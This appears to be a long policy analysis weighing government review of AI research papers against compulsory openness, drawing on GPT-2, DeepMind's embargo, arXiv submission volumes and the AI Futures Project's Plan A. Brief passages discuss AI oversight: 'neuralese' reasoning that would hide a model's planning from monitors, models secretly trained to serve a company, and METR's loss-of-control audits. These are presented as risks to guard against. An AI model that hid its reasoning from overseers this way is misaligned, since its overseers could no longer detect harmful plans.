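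OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Its 2018 charter had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, while making it more important to share research on safety and policy. In the announcement, OpenAI also said it thought nobody could control work like GPT-2 without slowing the whole field, because the techniques behind it were central to AI research in general. This is a difficulty for anyone designing a review scheme, unless the aim is to slow the field, as it is in MIRI's draft treaty.

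Outsiders disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research can continue sustainably only if researchers consider how people will misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for release but agreed that judging possible misuse takes experts from several fields.

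OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, while selected partners studied the bigger versions. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that determined people could replicate language models even if developers released nothing.

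By August, OpenAI knew of five groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Hagendorff pointed out that other organisations offered the same abilities on free websites, including one from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that wrote fake news on any subject.

A manuscript reviewer would have found little to remove from the GPT-2 paper. The model was a larger version of an earlier one, with more than ten times the parameters and trained on more than ten times the data. The useful finding was that enlarging a known kind of model gave it some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions without being trained for those tasks. OpenAI announced that finding but withheld the model.

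### From safety to competition

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mixture of texts in its training data, though the company kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly earlier.

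Anthropic gave a different reason. In a statement of its views on AI safety, also from March 2023, it wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. This is close to MIRI's argument. But Anthropic also builds and sells increasingly capable models, and the policy keeps its methods from its rivals.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules later. In 2022 it had produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to a count reported by Sifted. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described a new policy. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the policy as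 a tougher internal review with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, meant to stop competitors from benefiting. Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

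Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

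An embargo of this kind suits a commercial motive, because a six-month lead over a competitor is valuable, while a dangerous method is usually still dangerous six months later unless somebody has used the time to prepare a defence. Withholding an unflattering comparison protects only the company. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 fits a fear of misuse better, since the company explained the method, withheld the full model that people could misuse, and had no product to protect, though it set up a profit-making arm a month later. Anthropic's motive is harder to test from outside, because withholding methods for safety looks the same as withholding them for profit.

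Commercial secrecy already slows the spread of some methods, as a government review office would try to do, but companies choose what to hide based on their own interests. They may publish a dangerous method that no longer gives them an advantage, or hide a harmless paper that embarrasses them.

### What the measurements count

Nobody can count the papers that companies decided not to write, so the evidence is indirect. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify every paper from five leading AI conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched acknowledgements for company funding. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers preprints. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025)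 scored 13 developers on 100 things they could disclose about themselves and their main model.

| Source | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 conference papers, 2014–2024 | Share with a company author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021 | Everything after 2024; one company author among many counts the same as a whole company team |
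| Gnewuch and Ruas | Company funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers | 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 | Unacknowledged support; NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences; everything after 2022 |
| *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* | AI preprints | From about 1,000 a month in early 2021 to over 4,000 in mid-2025 | The importance of each paper |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosures by 13 developers | Average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025 | Whether a company publishes new methods |

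Both conference studies show the companies' share of papers falling modestly after about 2020. A smaller share need not mean fewer papers, because the five conferences Coakley and colleagues studied published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that large companies are turning to their own channels. Companies also still work with universities. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that joint papers have made up a growing share of papers at leading conferences since 2017–2018, but a steady share of preprints.

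The kind of research companies publish may have changed more than the amount. Since 2018, papers with a company author have tended to document their experiments more fully than purely academic papers, reversing the earlier pattern. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now send conferences mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, or that resembles ordinary academic research. If so, a government reviewer would be reading papers that the companies' own reviewers had already screened.

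The fall in the transparency index is hard to interpret because the index changed between 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of their 100 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added 55 new ones. Only 7 companies filed reports about themselves, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled the other 6 reports from public documents. A few companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025.

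The index is more useful for showing how little the leading companies reveal about how they build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or fewer of the 34 points available for disclosing this. IBM scored all 34, so a company can disclose this information and stay in business, though IBM was not competing to build the most capable model. Twenty of the 34 points concern data, nine concern computing, including energy and water, and only three concern training methods and code. A company would earn no points for publishing a better optimizer, which helps explain why DeepSeek, whose R1 paper set out its training method, scored well below the companies at the top.

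### What fits in a paper

Some advances are short enough to write down. The central operation of the Transformer takes one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each word in a text gets three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. The model multiplies a word's query by the key of every word it may use, and divides by the square root of d, the length of a key, to keep the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the word's new representation is the weighted average of the values. A competent programmer can write this in an afternoon. The code for an optimizer such as Muon is similarly short, and the code for the university group's halving method presumably is too.

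Even short ideas are harder to reproduce without code. Coakley and colleagues cite an attempt to repeat published AI experiments, which succeeded for 6 of 7 papers with shared code and data but only 5 of 15 with shared data alone. Another researcher rewrote the methods of 255 papers from scratch and got 63 per cent to work. A review office could therefore approve a manuscript and delay its code, which would slow many readers but stop few of the most skilled.

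Data is harder to pass on. A paper can describe how the developers used a program to discard bad web pages and a larger model to rewrite the rest, but readers still have to produce trillions of words themselves. The same goes for training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic marking. One might be a copy of a software project with a fault in it and tests that pass once the model repairs the fault. A company may build thousands of these, and a paper about them gives readers only the design. Much engineering knowledge is never written up, such as how to keep a training run going for weeks when some of its thousands of chips fail every day.

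Readers with few chips get less from a published idea. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a reader with eight chips can copy it exactly and still miss most of the benefit. A large company can also find out which of the hundreds of published methods still work in a big run. The list of those that fail is probably valuable, and companies have no reason to publish it. Even so, many of the methods that large developers now use could be worked out on a few chips.

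### How ideas leave without a paper

Employees carry much of this knowledge to their next job. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, about twelve people joined DeepMind's research and engineering staff for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, all direct competitors. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper and helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI in June 2026.

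Trade secret law bars people like Shazeer from taking files or handing over specific secrets, but they still remember which experiments failed. California, where most of these companies are based, also does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that DeepMind's staff losses grew at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and the company's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. The timing is weak evidence, since current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public. If the rules did contribute, they kept some papers from DeepMind's rivals but also drove away some of the people who could have written them. A government rule would cover every American company, so researchers could not avoid it by moving from DeepMind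 to Anthropic, but those who moved could still discuss their earlier work with new colleagues.

Some of what companies withhold also becomes public through leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. DeepMind's publication policy became public because staff described it to a newspaper.

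Competitors can also work out unpublished methods for themselves. Hagendorff borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "idea hazard" for the danger that merely hearing something is possible leads others to pursue it. Every successful product creates this hazard. DeepSeek's R1 may be an example, since it followed OpenAI's o1 within months even though OpenAI had not explained how o1 worked.

### Research done by AI inside companies

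AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, and little of that research is written up as manuscripts. In 2026 Anthropic published several of its own results, which IFP summarises. In a long-running test on speeding up the training of a model, Anthropic's models now do much better than people given the same time. In a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, the models proposed and tested their own hypotheses and improved performance by 97 per cent. Two human researchers working for a similar time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent. Anthropic also found that, over eight months, its models rapidly got better at open-ended tasks from its technical staff, in which the model has to choose an approach.

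The company was measuring its own product, and the comparison group had only two people. Whether the work has sped up progress overall is also in dispute. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

Suppose, though, that one of these models finds the halving method overnight. It changes the training code and records the test results, an engineer approves the change, and the company's next model costs half as much to train. An office that reviews manuscripts would miss this because nobody has written a paper. IFP worries that this kind of research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, giving the company a great deal of power before outsiders notice. Its first recommendation is that companies publicly share how far they have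 automated their research, and it also wants Congress to require openness about how they manage the risks. The resident auditors in Scher's list of checks would be more likely than a manuscript reviewer to notice the change to the training code.

### What a review office would still catch

Critics can argue that review would miss the most advanced research, and they are mostly right about the methods that give the leading companies their lead. If a company that trains on 10,000 chips found the halving method, the discovery would be worth as much to it as another 10,000 chips, or more than $300 million at the price of an H100, so it would have no reason to publish. The university group, which has eight chips, depends on papers for its grants and its students' careers, so it would post a preprint. If both made the discovery in the same month, the office would receive only the university group's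 manuscript.

Review could still matter, because the leading companies are only part of the problem. MIRI's drafters also fear that dangerous training will become cheap enough for small clusters and eventually home computers. Owners of those machines cannot hire researchers like Noam Shazeer, so they depend on published papers and code, including those from Chinese companies. Review would affect that source of information. It would also slow the leading companies a little, since they read public research too, though they would have learned some of the methods anyway when staff changed companies.

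The next major change in method may come from outside the companies. Muon began as a post by one American researcher, and an approach that replaced today's language models might also start with a few people and cheap hardware. If they published it, every company could use it within weeks. This possibility is the best argument for reviewing papers that save little compute today. Finding such a paper would also be the reviewers' hardest task. They would have to recognize an advance as important as the Transformer from small tests, and the companies best able to judge it would have strong reasons not to share their views.

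A company worried that review would delay its paper could also decide not to write it, and would lose little by doing so. The office would therefore mostly review papers from universities, small companies and independent researchers, along with whatever the large companies no longer needed to keep secret.

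## Preprints and university research under a review rule

The universities, small companies and independent researchers who would supply most of the office's manuscripts usually publish through arXiv, a free online archive of preprints. Before a submission goes online, volunteer moderators check that it is original research in the right category. They can refuse it, but they do not check whether its results are correct. arXiv's timetable, *Availability of submissions*, shows that a paper submitted just before 2 p.m. on a Monday normally appears at 8 p.m. the same day, while one submitted late on a Friday appears on Monday evening. Authors can later post a corrected version, but arXiv treats every announced paper as part of the permanent record.

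Many authors release their code on the same day through GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing software and models, and announce the paper on social media. Peer review comes later. Most AI researchers send their best work to conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, which take about four months to choose papers and let authors post preprints in the meantime. arXiv receives more computer science papers around the conference deadlines. *Article statistics for 2025* shows that the busiest months were October, with 13,732 papers after ICLR's late-September deadline, and May, with 13,037 in the month of NeurIPS's deadline. January had 8,432. A review office would face the same surges, with thousands of authors wanting an answer in the same few weeks.

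A government could require arXiv to refuse AI papers that lack official approval. This would be simple to enforce, but authors can publish without arXiv. The Muon optimizer first spread as code and a web post, so the rule would have to cover personal websites and code repositories too.

### How many papers arrive

Researchers submitted 9,869 papers to arXiv in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). The Polish broadcaster RMF24 gives 26,646 for September 2025 in *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026), so submissions rose by about half in the following year. The AI category grew fastest, more than sixfold in two years, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026). arXiv's *Authors and titles for July 2026* (2026) lists 4,580 entries in that category. The machine-learning category had at least 3,460 in January.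 The two overlap because authors can file one paper under several categories.

Nobody knows how many of these papers were written by AI. Moderators report more papers with very little content, more single studies split into several papers, and more dense AI-written text. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, described a four-page submission with fifty subsections, some of them empty. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that arXiv receives about 1,300 papers a day and has 150 to 300 volunteers to handle them.

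ArXiv has responded by tightening its rules. Since late 2025 it has taken computer science review articles only after a journal or conference has accepted them. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs that they did not check what an AI wrote, such as references to nonexistent papers (404 Media). Since October 1, it has limited each person to two submissions a month. Even so, according to the chair of arXiv's editorial council, good papers can wait days or weeks because moderators are busy with bad ones.

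Avasthi (2026) accepts that arXiv has a hard problem, but objects that its monthly limit makes the amount of science on record depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. A government office that had to approve every AI paper would create the same bottleneck, and its reviewers would need far more time per paper than arXiv's moderators do.

The number of papers submitted for review could grow much faster. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and the company warned that the others might contain errors. If a similar model wrote about training methods, one company could send the review office several hundred papers in a day.

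### A review office in numbers

If the office received 5,000 AI papers a month, slightly more than arXiv's AI category received in July, and a reviewer needed three hours to read each one and judge whether it matters, the work would take 15,000 hours a month. With each reviewer reading for 125 hours a month, the office would need 120 reviewers. A government could afford that, but it would be competing with AI companies for the people best able to do the job. At three hours each, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would occupy 17 of the reviewers for a month, but three hours is rarely enough for a new proof.

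The harder problem is that important papers are rare. Assume that 1 paper in 1,000 matters, that reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, and that they wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest. These rates are invented, and the 80 per cent is probably generous. The share of flagged papers that matter is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all papers that matter (0.001), s is the share of those that reviewers catch (0.8) and f is the share of ordinary papers that they wrongly flag (0.05). The result is 0.016, or about 1 in 63. Out of 5,000 papers, reviewers would flag four that matter and about 250 that don't, and they would let one important paper through.

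The result depends a great deal on the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Papers flagged each month | Share of them that matter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 1 in 63 |
| Reviewers wrongly flag only 1 per cent | 54 | 1 in 13 |
| Clerks first remove four papers in five, none of them important | 54 | 1 in 13 |
| One paper in 100 matters | 288 | 1 in 7 |
| A second review, just as accurate, of every flagged paper | 16 | 1 in 5 |

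The second review would also lose important papers, catching on average 3.2 of the original five and missing more than a third. This calculation assumes that the two reviews make unrelated mistakes, but a paper that looks minor to one reviewer because its tests were small will probably look minor to the next.

If one paper in 1,000 is important, there are five important papers a month, or sixty a year. If the office looks only for methods as important as the Transformer, there might be one a year among 60,000 papers. Reviewers with the same accuracy would flag about 3,000 papers a year and have an 80 per cent chance of catching that one.

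Clerks could do some of the sorting from titles. Of the first fifty papers in the July list, only about ten seem to be about making language models or AI agents more capable or cheaper. The others include papers on air traffic control, farming advice and rare diseases. But some titles are hard to classify. "Auto-FL-Research" describes AI agents that look for better methods of federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A hospital network might use federated learning to protect patients' privacy, but it is close to the distributed training that MIRI's draft treaty would restrict.

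The office would also need to test flagged papers. Running the method from each of the 254 papers for a week on eight H100 chips would require about 80 more staff and 470 chips. These tests would confirm a saving like the one in the university group's halving paper, but they would not show whether the advantage grows in a large run. Running each method for a week on 1,000 chips would keep about 59,000 chips in constant use, and those chips would cost about $1.9 billion at the price MIRI's drafters quote.

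The office could use AI to read papers, as Scher suggests and as some scientists already do. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that nobody can look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that AI judges may favour work that resembles past research. A screening model trained on earlier breakthroughs could therefore miss a new kind. Authors could also run a similar model on their drafts and reword them until they passed.

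### Four papers in hindsight

"Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the Transformer, appeared on arXiv on June 12, 2017. It reports training its larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, about the amount of equipment the university group has. Its smaller model translated English into German better than a Facebook system and a Google system, and took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, compared with 9.6 × 10¹⁸ for Facebook's and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for Google's. The saving was therefore about 3× or 7×, depending on the comparison. If the office flagged any method that saved more than a factor of five, it would have flagged the paper only if the reviewer had chosen the Google system for comparison.

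"Attention Is All You Need" gave a reviewer little reason to expect that models using its design would write essays and software. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later, Google's BERT followed in October 2018, and most people saw the value of making such models very large only with GPT-3 in 2020.

FlashAttention, a May 2022 paper from Stanford and the University at Buffalo, would have been much easier to judge. A chip running a Transformer spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of its main memory. FlashAttention rearranges the calculation into small blocks that fit in the chip's faster memory, which gives exactly the same answers with up to nine times fewer memory transfers. The researchers released their code, so a reviewer with one suitable chip could have confirmed the speed-up in an afternoon. PyTorch included the method within ten months.

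FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than the method it replaced. An official who judged it by operation count, the measure in MIRI's November text, would have let it through, although it makes the same training run finish sooner on the same chips. The broader draft on the book's site would have covered it.

DeepSeek's scoring method for reasoning models first appeared in February 2024, in a paper about mathematics. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent, but the paper presented it mainly as a way to save memory. Nearly everyone saw a useful refinement with a modest gain, as a reviewer would have, until R1 made the method's importance clear eleven months later.

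In these three cases, the field took between ten months and a year to put the method to its most important early use. An office with a deadline of 30 or 60 days would have to recognise some methods long before the field did. Its one advantage would be the power to demand extra tests from the authors, but the decisive tests for the Transformer and for DeepSeek's method were much larger experiments that nobody had yet thought worth running.

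The fourth paper, "The Wiola Architecture for Efficient Small Language Models", is seven pages long, and its four authors posted it in July 2026. An official would have to decide whether a new design for small models also works in large ones, without knowing the results of later research. Looking only at famous papers also leaves out the hundreds of designs and refinements that had equally promising small tests and led nowhere. An office strict enough to stop the Transformer in 2017 would have stopped many of those as well.

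### Who would carry the burden

A doctoral student in the university group who finishes the halving paper in April will want to send it to NeurIPS in May. Conference referees read submissions in confidence, but there are thousands of them in many countries, so a government might decide that sending them a paper counts as disclosure. The student would then have to wait for the office's review before submitting. A 60-day review would miss the NeurIPS deadline, and the ICLR deadline is not until late September. In the meantime, another group might post the same idea.

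The review office could give each author a dated receipt to prove who had the idea first, but the receipt would not replace the citations and job offers that come from having the paper online. If the office held the paper back indefinitely, a student author might also have no publication to put in a thesis.

Universities are less equipped to handle such rules than large companies, which have lawyers, but better equipped than independent researchers, who have nobody. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, only 37.5 per cent of respondents felt positive about their institution's help in preventing misuse of their work, and 14 per cent had no such help. Most universities have an ethics board, but these boards mainly protect people who take part in experiments, and few have anyone who could advise on whether a training method is dangerous.

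Researchers already object to small changes in publishing rules. When arXiv announced that it would require a full English version of every paper, it received more than 45 opposing comments within weeks. Its administrators told Physics Today that this was a record. The requirement added work for researchers who write in other languages. A review rule would burden foreign collaborators more, and evidence from pathogen research and the China Initiative suggests that some would stop working with Americans or leave the United States.

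Joint papers would also be the easiest to keep outside a review rule. According to The Insider, arXiv counts a joint paper only against the uploader's monthly limit, so co-authors can divide submissions among themselves. If the uploader had to seek approval, a team with members in Pittsburgh and Paris could have the Paris member upload everything. If every author had to seek approval, the Pittsburgh member would need permission to join a paper that the Paris member could publish alone, and the simplest solution would be to leave the Pittsburgh member out.

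Safety researchers would have a problem under a review rule, because some of their methods also make AI more useful. On the day the Transformer paper appeared, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind posted a paper on learning from human preferences. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A program learned to predict the answers, and the robot was trained to do what the program predicted people would like. The researchers wanted a way to give machines goals that are difficult to write down, which is a central problem in AI safety. Companies later used the method to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, which brought much money and talent into the field. An official could reasonably have classified the paper as either safety or capabilities research.

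If officials exempted safety research from review, authors would have a reason to describe their work as safety research. Without an exemption, safety researchers would have to wait like everyone else, including those with information that other developers need quickly, such as a flaw in a widely used model.

In a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found that a strong majority thought machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. The question was about the field's own institutions, and the respondents had little trust in national militaries, so they might object to an office run by a defence agency. Another survey, cited by Kaffee and colleagues, found that 59 per cent of language-processing researchers thought it unethical to build systems that people can easily misuse. Neither survey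 included a question about withholding a harmless-looking method because it saves computation, and AI academics do not seem to have been surveyed about compulsory government review.

Kaffee and colleagues also summarise Marchant and Pope's 2009 case against forbidding lines of research. Marchant and Pope argued that countries rarely agree on such bans, that laws become outdated in a fast-moving field, and that politicians can misuse these laws for narrow interests. They also argued that nobody can predict which advances will have harmful uses, and the cases examined in hindsight mostly support this.

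### Narrower designs

The office could review only papers whose experiments used more than a set amount of computation. If the limit were 10²² operations, the level at which MIRI's draft would begin to require approval for training runs, the university group could publish without review unless its experiments ran all eight of its chips at full speed for about two weeks. Nearly all academic work would be exempt.

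A compute limit would have exempted the Transformer paper, whose larger model used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than 400 times below the limit. FlashAttention also needed only modest tests. DeepSeek's 2024 paper would have exceeded the limit because the company first trained its model on 500 billion tokens of text. Multiplying six operations by 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens gives about 2 × 10²². But DeepSeek could have tested the paper's scoring method on a smaller model and published it separately. A compute threshold therefore spares universities, but it does little to stop publication of the ideas that worry MIRI.

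The office could have 14 days to object to a paper, after which the author could publish. If methods improve 3× a year, the rest of the field would become only about 4 per cent more efficient in that time, and a student could plan around the wait. The office would not need to read every paper. Twenty reviewers could read about 830 of the 5,000 papers each month and approve the rest unread. If they chose at random, they would catch about 13 per cent of the important ones, so the scheme would depend on choosing the right papers.

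The office would also be vulnerable to a flood of submissions. Anyone who wanted to get a paper past it could submit dozens of machine-written ones at the same time and wait for the review deadline to pass. ArXiv's limit of two papers a month is one defence, but a determined group could spread its submissions across many names.

An office could let authors publish the paper immediately but hold back the code for a few months. This would have slowed the spread of FlashAttention, which takes unusual skill to program well, but would have done little to slow the halving method. Hagendorff distinguishes single inventions from the many small ones that gradually add up to something dangerous. None of these designs would affect the small inventions much, because no individual paper would seem worth delaying.

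Under a voluntary consultation scheme, authors worried about their work could ask an official for confidential advice before publishing. This would suit safety researchers, who often have such worries and nobody to ask, and it would need only a few staff. The cryptographers' voluntary scheme is the closest precedent, but it served a much smaller field.

An official's objection to a paper gives away information. If the office tells the university group not to publish the halving method, the group also learns that experts think the method is valuable. An author could submit several ideas and use the objections to decide which one to develop. The office could limit this by giving the same cautious reply to many harmless papers, but honest authors would then hold back harmless work.

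## The opposite proposal of compulsory openness

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed slowing AI while making almost every method public, whereas a review office would slow it by keeping some methods out of print. *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario, which it calls Plan A, whereas its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

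The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the underlying agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both countries can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a country that hid the rest would need more than ten years to build a dangerous AI with them.

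The two governments would also limit how capable the AI in these data centres could become, and raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work out how to control smarter ones.

None of this requires publication, since American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centres and keep their findings confidential. The project considered four ways of handling the information and recommends the most open one.

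### What would leave the data centre

Under total research transparency, companies would develop new models only in special research data centres. The centres would prevent everyone, including the company's own staff, from looking directly at the model weights, some of the training data and some settings. Anyone could ask for the rest, such as code, prompts and the AI's written reasoning.

To make the weights harder to steal, a data centre could send out only about a megabyte a second. Users would bid for a share of this connection, and a copy of everything sent would go into a free public database. At full speed, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 12 days to send, so the speed limit alone would not protect it. But because the traffic would be public, a thief would have to hide the weights in it. If they made up a thousandth of the traffic, the theft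 would take about 32 years, which fits Alexander's claim that it would take decades. The university group's halving method would take less than a second to send.

Outsiders could also rent chips inside a research centre and run experiments on a company's half-trained models. The university group would probably have to work there too, since the agreement would have moved nearly all AI chips to inspected sites. Rivals could then read the group's code before it had written a paper.

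Under filtered transparency, the researchers would work inside a guarded boundary alongside American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would write reports on the work, and both governments would approve what the public could read. The weights of finished models would go to other data centres that run them for customers. Researchers could go home, taking whatever they remembered.

Algorithmic security would close that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and stopping them from communicating with anyone outside. The reports would stop too, because somebody could hide pieces of the weights in them. Everyone outside, including the two governments, would have to trust the auditors' judgement.

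The last option is to ban AI research that needs a lot of computation. Inspectors could enforce this by counting chips and visiting sites, without seeing any code. The project compares this with MIRI's proposal, though Article VIII of that proposal would also forbid publishing some research. In the scenario, such a shutdown lasts about six months in 2029.

| Option | What leaves the research data centre | Estimated leak of algorithmic progress | New models allowed? |
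|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all methods, code and results, to everyone; weights only to data centres that serve customers | about 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, weights for customer data centres, and the researchers themselves | about 47% | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for customer data centres | about 14% | Yes |
| Shutdown | Nothing, since large-scale research stops | No estimate | No |

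### How much would leak

The three percentages are guesses, which the project calls very rough. Its members are not security experts and would like people who are to make their own estimates. The percentages depend on how much algorithmic progress consists of ideas that people can pass on, such as a new model design, and how much consists of large datasets. Total transparency does not try to protect ideas, so the 67 per cent presumably reflects the share of all progress that comes from ideas, with most of the remaining third in data.

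On these figures, guarding the building but letting people go home would prevent only about 30 per cent of the leakage that total transparency allows, while keeping people inside would prevent about 80 per cent.

The differences look larger over several years. If methods improved 3× a year, they would improve 243-fold in five years. A secret project that received 67 per cent of that progress, counted in doublings, would gain about 40-fold. At 47 per cent it would gain about 13-fold, and at 14 per cent only about 2-fold. These figures assume that the methods leak immediately. The forecasting project gives no time scale, and says that forecasts with one would be more useful.

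In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million by the start of 2029 and uses roughly half for AI research. The covert project would therefore have about 0.5% as many chips as open research. Publication would not help it catch up, because the open projects would use the same methods.

But the covert project may not need to catch up. If a dangerous model requires a fixed amount of computation, a 40-fold improvement in methods would let 500,000 chips do the work of 20 million. Under the proposal, the two governments would reduce the number of new methods that could leak by pushing companies to improve their models mainly by using more chips. Where companies did improve their methods, the governments would steer them towards gains that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks.

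Plan A therefore both restricts research and makes it public. Each government would see what the other's companies were doing, and the two could agree to ban a method they disliked. Officials deciding whether to ban the halving method would face the same question as a manuscript reviewer, but the method would already be public, and a ban could only stop companies from using it in the inspected data centres.

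### Why the project prefers openness

A company gains most from the halving method while its rivals don't have it, but under Plan A they would get it the same day. The company would have less reason to pay for the search, because everyone else's costs would fall along with its own. The project thinks the race for secret methods is one of the main reasons companies take risks with safety.

The proposal's example is "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in its own internal code instead of readable English. Many researchers think that losing readable reasoning would be dangerous, because such reasoning is one of the few ways to notice a model planning something harmful. Each company still has a reason to study neuralese in case a rival develops it first. If all research were public, a company would know that nobody was working on neuralese and would gain little by starting.

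This argument is weaker for people who don't work for profit. Keller Jordan gave the Muon optimizer away, and academics would still want credit for discoveries. Some readers of the plan also think the project underestimates the value of being first, even by a few weeks.

The second argument is about who can check a company's safety claims. In Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes what checking involved in 2026. METR wanted to report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to tie each question to a specific risk in advance, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the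 information, and when more people saw it, they raised points the group had missed.

Total transparency would let outsiders examine everything before deciding what matters. Officials would benefit because the people who understand the newest systems now mostly work for the companies they are trying to regulate. A court could see whether a regulator was treating a company unfairly, and researchers could check whether a company had trained a model to secretly serve the company's interests.

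The project admits that openness would help covert projects, but it worries more about bad regulation. The leak estimates can't show whether this judgement is right, because nobody has a comparable estimate of how much openness would improve a government's decisions.

### What openness would cost

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, takes nearly the opposite view. It warns that stolen or leaked methods could save an adversary years of work, and treats protecting them as a matter of national security.

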